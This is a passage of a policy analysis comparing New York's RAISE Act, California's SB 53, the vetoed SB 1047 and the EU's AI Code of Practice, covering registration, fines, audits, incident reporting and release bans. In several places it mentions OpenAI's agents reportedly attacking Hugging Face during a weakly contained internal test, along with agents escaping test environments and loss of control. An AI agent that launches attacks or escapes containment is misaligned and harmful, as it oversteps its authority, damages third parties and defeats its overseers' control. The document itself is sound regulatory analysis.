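Unlike California, New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

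The statement must also identify owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has a beneficial interest of at least 5 per cent or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only those with at least 50 per cent.

The act keeps the contact details off DIGIT's public list of registered companies but doesn't say whether the ownership information should appear on it.

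After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement, or for filing false information and failing to correct it. It doesn't need the Attorney General to sue first, whereas SB 53's fines require a lawsuit. A full year of daily fines comes to only $365,000. But the act allows other penalties as well, and the Attorney General could argue that failing to file carries a fine of up to $1 million because the disclosure statement is itself a required document.

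The clause on daily fines has a drafting error. It refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read this as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company contesting a fine could raise the point.

The developers also pay for the office. DFS must divide the cost of administering the act among them in proportional shares, though the act doesn't specify how to calculate them. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for the work at $10.4 million. If that covered one year and five companies split it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

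New York's office can recover the cost of hiring specialists through fees on the companies it oversees, so it need not compete with schools or hospitals for state money. This gives New York a practical advantage over California, since SB 53 has no such fee.

### The penalty scale

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one. If a company skipped a promised safeguard for three models and a court counted three violations, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Under the June bill, it would have been $70 million.

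The higher maximum for later violations is useful mainly against a company that keeps breaking its framework, though even that amount would be small for a developer with billions in revenue. The act doesn't specify whether a later violation has to resemble the first, so a company that failed to report an incident in 2027 could face the higher maximum for a misleading statement in 2029.

The June bill's injunctions might have mattered more to a large company than its fines, because a court order could have delayed a profitable product. The final act mentions only monetary penalties, but it preserves remedies under other laws. New York's Attorney General could therefore still look for an older statute that allows an injunction, as California's Attorney General did when he sued OpenAI.

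### Preparations by December 2026

On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Finance.ua describes him as a former general counsel and compliance chief at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance tools. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join over the following weeks and months. The state hadn't announced how large the office would become.

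Registration began in November. The National Law Review reports that DFS has also issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. A spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

DFS appears not to have proposed any formal regulations by the end of November. It can use guidance to tell companies when and how to file, but it would need a regulation to create new binding duties under section 1429. The act will probably take effect on 1 January with few requirements beyond those in its own text.

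The Attorney General's office has also been preparing, and on 17 November it announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's larger fines.

In the same month, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from the Empire AI consortium. The Paypers reports that the centre will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. This could give the office technical expertise it would otherwise have to hire.

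Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies a weakness in this plan: the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models. The researchers could test released models for dangerous behaviour, but they couldn't check most of what a company does with its models internally. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the centre's co-chairs, nevertheless told CBS News in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that the centre would work on ways to stop agents from escaping their test environments.

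Hochul has said she may seek further rules, and Spangler reports that these could include a "kill switch" for AI systems. DIGIT can require more information but not a kill switch, so the legislature would probably have to pass another law.

### Did New York surrender its law or trade it?

On one reading, New York replaced its own law with California's. The negotiations support this, since Hochul started from SB 53 and lawmakers had to bargain for every change to it. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce the differences between state laws, and Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the two states.

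On the other reading, New York traded a release ban for a regulator that can add detail later. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, said the agreement went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways" and would lead to greater disclosure and further legislation. *RTFB the RAISE Act* had already called the June version "centrally a transparency bill", so on this view the amendment kept the bill's main purpose and served it better.

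DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to obtain much of the information that the June bill would have given officials, including safety plans and detailed test results. It could also respond to a new problem within months, whereas a fixed list in a statute might stay out of date for years.

The first reading is more accurate for the release ban. DIGIT can demand more documents, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model that those documents show to be dangerous. The June bill gave New York's courts that power, and DIGIT can't restore it by regulation.

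The value of the trade also depends on whether officials use DIGIT's power to consider new requirements. The act doesn't oblige DIGIT to adopt any, and a later governor could leave the power unused. The June bill's duties would have applied no matter how active the regulator was, although someone would still have had to enforce them.

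## What would SB 1047 have required that the two laws do not?

Unlike SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The version lawmakers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would also have required yearly audits and checks on the customers of large data centres, and created a new state board. Lawmakers passed the bill on 28 and 29 August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month.

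### The models and harms it covered

SB 1047 applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of such a model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Like New York's June 2025 bill, SB 1047 had no revenue test.

The harms that the bill aimed to prevent, which it called critical harms, were:

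1. mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
3. the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person;
4. other grave harms of comparable severity.

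SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks would have covered a hacker who used a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid, a case the later laws leave out. The bill also counted a series of attacks together instead of requiring a single incident, but it did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 doesn't require the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as New York's original bill did. SB 1047 didn't either, and required only that a model "materially enabled" the harm.

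### Safeguards before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to:

1. protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources;
2. be able to shut it down promptly and fully;
3. write, publish and carry out a safety and security protocol;
4. take reasonable care to adopt any other measures needed to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

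SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping a model's training and every copy they controlled. Lawfare calls this a "kill-switch" mechanism. Developers would have had to describe when they would use it, but could choose those conditions themselves. A company that had published its model's weights wouldn't have had to stop others from running them. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if an electricity company relied on the model.

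An earlier draft named shutdown and deletion as remedies. Lawmakers removed that wording in August 2024, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, but the enrolled text still let a court grant any relief it considered appropriate.

The protocol resembled the framework that SB 53 requires, but SB 1047 set a standard for its contents. Its protections had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the company carried them out. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell easily whether the company had followed them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, which could itself have been a violation under SB 1047.

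### Reasonable care and the release ban

SB 1047 would also have required a developer to meet several duties before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

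Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law, and the bill listed factors for courts to consider in applying it: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those for comparably powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with competitors would have put pressure on a company whose precautions fell behind the rest of the industry, but it would have done less to improve precautions if every company's were poor.

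SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no such duty. The California Legislature and the New York State Senate state in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings don't oblige a company to do anything.

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing or using a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Under the enrolled text, a company could have released a model capable of serious harm if its safeguards made the risk reasonable, and it would not have needed an official's approval before the release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the ban too broadly, as covering any model that posed an unreasonable risk "or could enable critical harm". New York's legislature put a similar ban in its June 2025 bill and later repealed that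 ban.

The bill also dealt with harm from versions of a model that other people had modified. The blogger thezvi writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer stayed responsible for a version that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The enrolled text is less clear. It defines a model derivative to include a copy with a small amount of fine-tuning only if that fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, so on a literal reading the definition excluded cheap fine-tuning. The original developer would still have had to test for the risk that later modifications made its own model dangerous. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't impose this kind of downstream liability.

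### Outside checks

SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported any violations of the developer's safety duties. The developer would have had to publish the report with limited redactions and give the Attorney General the full version on request. Earlier versions of SB 53 also included an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but lawmakers removed it in September 2025.

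SB 1047 would also have required a developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior executive, to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the company could follow its safety protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. Neither later law requires a comparable signed statement from an executive.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident, much like the one in New York's June 2025 bill, included near misses and the theft or escape of a model's weights, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

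SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have protected employees in any role, including product engineers, whom SB 53 probably leaves out. They would also have protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Any of these people could have reported a dangerous model to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if the model was below the compute threshold and their employer had broken no law.

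SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee its rules. The members were to include experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, as well as people from the AI industry and the open-source community. No member, including those from industry, could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Each year, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds and written binding audit rules, subject to the board's approval.

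SB 1047 also regulated companies that rent out computing power. It covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, business purpose and payment details, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to cut off the customer's computing power. These checks could have alerted a cloud company to a large training run by an unknown developer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent because they apply only to developers.

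### The three laws compared

In this table, "dropped" means that the later law has no equivalent duty of its own.

| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties for any developer above the compute and cost thresholds | Changed: full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Changed: same as California |
| Cybersecurity protections before training | Changed: the framework describes how the company secures unreleased weights | Changed: same as California |
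| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Dropped | Dropped |
| Published safety plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Changed: published plan, with the standard left to the company | Changed: same, but described "in detail" |
| Carrying out the plan as written | Kept | Kept |
| Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | Kept, with a justification added | Kept, with a justification added |
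| Attorney General's access to the unredacted plan | Dropped | Dropped, though the state's AI office could require plans by regulation |
| Risk assessment with repeatable test records | Changed: published summaries of assessments and results | Changed: same as California |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable | Dropped | Dropped |
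| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | Dropped | Dropped |
| Executive's signed compliance statement | Dropped | Dropped |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, including some near misses | Changed: 15 days and a narrower definition | Changed: 72 hours kept, with California's definition |
| Whistleblower protection for all employees and some contractors | Changed: employees who manage incident risk | Dropped: general state law applies |
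| Board of Frontier Models and yearly regulations | Dropped: a department advises the Legislature | Changed: an office can add reporting rules |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Changed: up to $1 million per violation | Changed: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions and damages | Dropped, but other laws still apply | Dropped, but other laws still apply |
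| Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Kept, if the state funds it | Dropped |

Some of the provisions labeled "changed" differ greatly from those in SB 1047. A 72-hour reporting deadline isn't much use if the narrower definition excludes the event, and an outsider can't repeat a test from a published summary.

### Penalties for a $500 million model

SB 1047 would have capped its main fine at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices, for a first violation and 30 per cent for each later one. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

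| Violation by a large developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation, with harm or an imminent threat | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each later violation of that kind | $150 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Three such violations in total | $350 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| First failure to publish a safety plan, with no harm or threat | No fine | $1 million | $1 million |

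The figures for SB 53 and the RAISE Act assume that the company also broke a duty that carries a fine, such as following its framework. For a model that barely passed the $100 million cost threshold, SB 1047's maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts New York's June 2025 bill set for every model.

Under the enrolled text, a violation that injured one person was enough for the percentage fine, although Thezvi's guide says the violation had to cause or enable a critical harm. Without any harm or imminent threat, the state could still have asked for an injunction, such as an order to publish a missing plan, but it couldn't have imposed the percentage fine. Smaller fines for retaliating against whistleblowers and for computing cluster operators that skipped their customer checks didn't depend on harm.

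Under SB 1047, a large company whose model caused a catastrophe would have owed a fine only if it had also violated the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* omits this condition when it says the bill would have held large companies liable for catastrophic harms their models caused. SB 53 also penalizes companies only for breaking its rules, whether or not anyone dies. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly treats the law's $1 million maximum as the penalty for a mass-casualty event and calculates a price of $20,000 per life for 50 deaths.

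In IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Lily Li, the founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, calls the penalty structure a significant change. It helps the state act early, because the Attorney General can seek a fine as soon as a company fails to publish or report. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes but didn't get them.

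SB 1047 would have provided much stronger remedies than the two laws after a harmful violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, he relied on older laws. SB 1047 would have given him an AI-specific claim, but he would first have had to prove a violation. The release ban exempted "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could have argued that the ban didn't apply to an internal test. Bonta could have answered that a test with such weak containment wasn't reasonable, or relied on the duty to take reasonable care before training, which had no exception for tests.

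### Is "weaker" the right word?

Transformer called SB 53 the "much weaker bill", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety because of its release ban, on accountability because of its audits and on governance because of its board. These judgements are sound on those provisions, but they don't establish whether the later laws are weaker on everything else.

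Some of SB 53's apparent additions were already in SB 1047, which would have required developers to ensure that their protocol was "implemented as written" and to put senior staff in charge of compliance. SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework is therefore about equal to SB 1047's. SB 53 has the advantage that a company can be fined for breaking its framework before anyone is harmed, but it gives the company more freedom over what to promise.

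SB 1047 would also have required a company to assess a model and install safeguards before using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, and the release ban would have applied to that use too. The company would have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement within 30 days of the first such use. Further statements would have been due yearly, but only while the model remained in commercial or public use, which may not have included a model used only for internal research. SB 53's quarterly summaries are more frequent and clearly cover such a model. They are a stronger reporting rule, but they don't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

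The later laws are stronger on false statements. SB 1047 would have banned false or misleading claims about a safety protocol only when they also violated another provision of state law, so it would have added little to existing law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create a separate offence, with a good-faith exception, and extend it to statements about catastrophic risk in general.

The later laws also contain several requirements that SB 1047 lacked:

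- **A public report at release.** SB 1047 made developers keep test records and send compliance statements to the Attorney General, but they didn't have to publish results when a model came out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a summary by release day.
- **Reasons for changes and redactions.** Companies must explain material changes to their plans and any redactions.
- **More ways to report danger.** Both laws add the 24-hour rule for urgent incidents and let the public file reports. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to a manager or a federal authority, while SB 1047's retaliation clause covered only reports to two state officials.
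- **Registration in New York.** Large developers must disclose their owners and pay for the office that oversees them.

SB 53's coverage rules are also stronger in some cases. SB 1047 would have exempted a model trained with 10^26 operations or slightly more once computing fell below $1 per 10^18 operations, because the training would then have cost less than $100 million. The state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. SB 53 has no cost test, and it expressly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning together with the compute used in the original training run. SB 1047 had no rule for combining the two, so a developer whose model passed the threshold only through later training could have argued that the model wasn't covered. But SB 1047 would have been stricter with well-funded start-ups that have little revenue.

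SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than SB 1047 at stopping dangerous releases, verifying what companies do, and punishing violations that cause harm. They are about as strong in requiring a company to follow its own plan, and stronger in requiring public information at release, requiring honesty, and fining violations that haven't hurt anyone.

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives expert help with making a pathogen and has safeguards that are easy to bypass. If the company publishes these findings honestly and releases the model as its framework allows, it complies with both current laws, but SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop the release. If the company lies about the findings and keeps the model in a secure laboratory, it faces a fine of up to $1 million under either current law. Under SB 1047, the lie would have brought the percentage fine only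 if it caused harm or an imminent threat.

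## How do the two laws compare with the EU's code of practice?

The European Union began regulating the same companies in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. Its AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can meet them. The Code is stricter than either state law on most points. It covers more models and more kinds of harm, normally requires outsiders to test a model, and bars developers from proceeding with a model if they themselves find its risk unacceptable. But developers publish less under the Code than under the state laws.

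### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, roughly what the state laws call foundation models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties for every provider, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content, and further duties for models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk can come from a model's wide reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

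The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals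 with systemic risk.

A company that doesn't follow the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

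In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta weren't on the list. Meta had refused to sign, objecting that the Code would hold back innovation and criticising Europe's whole approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but must prove its compliance another way.

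### What signatories of the safety chapter promise

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A signatory must first write a framework for managing systemic risk and finalize it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Within five business days of finalizing it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. A near miss can trigger an earlier review.

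The company then identifies each model's risks. Four are always on the list:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
3. large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population.

It also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

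The company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must explain how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail.

The code requires safeguards to hold up when people try to break them, for example by fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. The company must also specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. An appendix lists protections such as encrypting the weights and running background checks on staff who can access them. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.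 A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

The company submits a Model Report to the AI Office, in which it justifies its decision to proceed and explains what conditions would invalidate that justification. It includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can look at the model's behaviour as well as its scores.

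Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model before release, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that has already gone through the process or that predates the Code. The company is also exempt if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company has to give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

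A separate commitment in the code covers serious incidents. The first report must describe the harm, the events that led to it, the victims and the company's response. The company must send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York require only a short description of the incident, which doesn't have to explain the cause.

The Code's wording on retaliation is weaker. It mentions not punishing people who give authorities information about systemic risks only as an example of a "healthy risk culture". CSIS points out that the EU's separate whistleblower directive also applies. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool open to contractors as well as employees. SB 53's new whistleblower chapter does not cover contractors.

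### Six points of comparison

| | EU's AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the full duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Range of risks | Four fixed risks and any other systemic risk the company identifies | Catastrophic risk only | Same as California |
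| Who sees the documents | AI Office sees full versions; the public sees summaries where necessary | The public sees redacted versions; Cal OES sees internal-use summaries | Same, with DIGIT in place of Cal OES |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | Same as California |
| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
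| Model with an unacceptable risk | The company can't proceed | No rule except any in the company's own framework | Same as California |

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Given which three are listed, the count probably misses some newer models that exceed the states' threshold. The EU also has no revenue test. A start-up with little income that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have the full EU duties, with some simplifications for small companies, but only the lighter duties in California and New York.

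The Code also sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for its fixed risks. Its cyberattack category includes models that make it much easier for a person to carry out an attack, a case the states' definition mostly leaves out.

The two state laws require more public disclosure than the code. A signatory to the code has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California and New York require companies to publish the framework itself and a report for each new model, with limited redactions, but neither law requires them to send officials the unredacted text. EU officials can therefore check promises in passages that the public never sees, while a watchdog group in California can compare a company's public promises with its system cards without waiting for a regulator.

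Outside evaluation was controversial in Europe too. According to CSIS, the industry argued that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The requirement is narrower than the yearly audit in SB 1047, because the Code's outside evaluators test the model, while the company normally checks whether it followed its own framework.

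### When a company has to report an incident

The Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The state deadlines apply only if the event meets the narrower definition of a critical safety incident:

| Harm | EU's Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
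| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The EU's Code gives developers longer to report incidents than New York does, except for those involving infrastructure. California's ordinary deadline of 15 days is at least as long as any in the Code, and CSIS lists the same deadline for Illinois and Massachusetts. CSIS nonetheless writes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most US bills.

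The breadth of the EU definition matters more than the length of the reporting deadline. A serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified, although Cal OES concluded that it didn't meet California's threshold. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 21 July, its first report would have been due on 26 July. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach wasn't "serious", which the chapter doesn't define, or that the Code didn't cover the models in its internal test.

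### Holding back a model

The code's rule on unacceptable risk limits what a developer can do with a model, while most of the other differences concern how much a developer has to find out and whom it has to tell. A signatory can develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again before proceeding.

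California requires a developer to describe how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model, but not to reach a particular decision. Suppose tests show that a model gives expert help with making a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. A developer that has signed the EU code can't release the model if its own criteria make this risk unacceptable. In California, a developer could release it and report the results honestly, unless its own framework ruled out the release.

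The deepest difference is the power to stop a release. New York's DIGIT would lack that power even if it demanded documents much like the EU's Model Reports and found them alarming.

The EU rule still depends heavily on the company, which chooses the tiers and decides whether a model has reached one. A company could set them so high that it rarely has to stop, but the Code makes this harder by requiring measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification that the AI Office can read in full. SB 1047's release ban would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Under the Code, the company decides first, and the Commission would have to challenge its criteria as inadequate under the AI Act.

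### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company has signed the Code and releases the model in Europe, California and New York on Monday 1 March 2027.

| When | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Framework on the company's website | Framework on the website; disclosure statement and fee to DIGIT | Notice to the Commission; final framework by 15 February, with a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
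| 1 March | Public transparency report with risk summaries | The same | Full Model Report to the AI Office |
| Every three months by default | Internal-use summary to Cal OES | Internal-use summary to DIGIT | No equivalent filing |
| By 1 September | No further report unless the company substantially modifies the model | The same | Updated Model Report, with some exceptions |

The AI Office can accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 22 March in this example, if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The September update applies if the model is still among the company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip it if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

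A company could satisfy all three sets of rules with one framework if it covered the states' ten subjects and the Code's risk tiers. It could use the same transparency report in both states, and a detailed system card could also serve as the public summary under the Code. It could also publish its full Model Report and use that everywhere, but few companies would want to, because the report has to describe their security measures and their plans for the next six months. Companies are more likely to write a public report and a longer confidential one.

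If the company learns on 10 March that the model has carried out a serious cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, it has to tell the AI Office by 15 March but probably doesn't have to report to either state. If it instead learns that day that it lost control of the model and someone died, its report is due in New York on 13 March, in the EU on 20 March and in California on 25 March.

### One framework or several?

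METR (2025) published a template for a single company framework, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. Companies had also tended to keep one main document. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the industry with the Code's rules on risk governance and listed one framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI (its Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

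OpenAI has since added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The Midas Project's September complaint under SB 53 centres on this framework. The framework's four risk categories are the four fixed risks in the Code, and it sorts models into tiers, as the Code requires. This match suggests that OpenAI wrote it at least partly for European regulators.

Combining the documents would be simpler, but SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep them separate. Once a company includes its European commitments in its California framework, the Attorney General can seek a fine if the company breaks any of them. A separate document might avoid this, unless a court decided that the EU document also counted as a framework under SB 53.

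### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the enforcement powers began.

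The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can evaluate a model even before release and restrict access to the EU market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state agency comparable powers.

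EU fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while a first violation in either state can bring a fine of at most $1 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

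The Commission began by requesting information, probably on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but on 26 August Borak (2026) was already reporting, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had confirmed the requests.

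More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Mondaq, these were companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. In a separate set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It hasn't named the recipients, though they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

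The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that officials were still reviewing the replies and that the requests themselves didn't establish a violation. The EU has much stronger powers than the states, but its early enforcement hadn't shown how strictly it would judge a company's safety decisions.

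### Do the state laws only repeat European duties?

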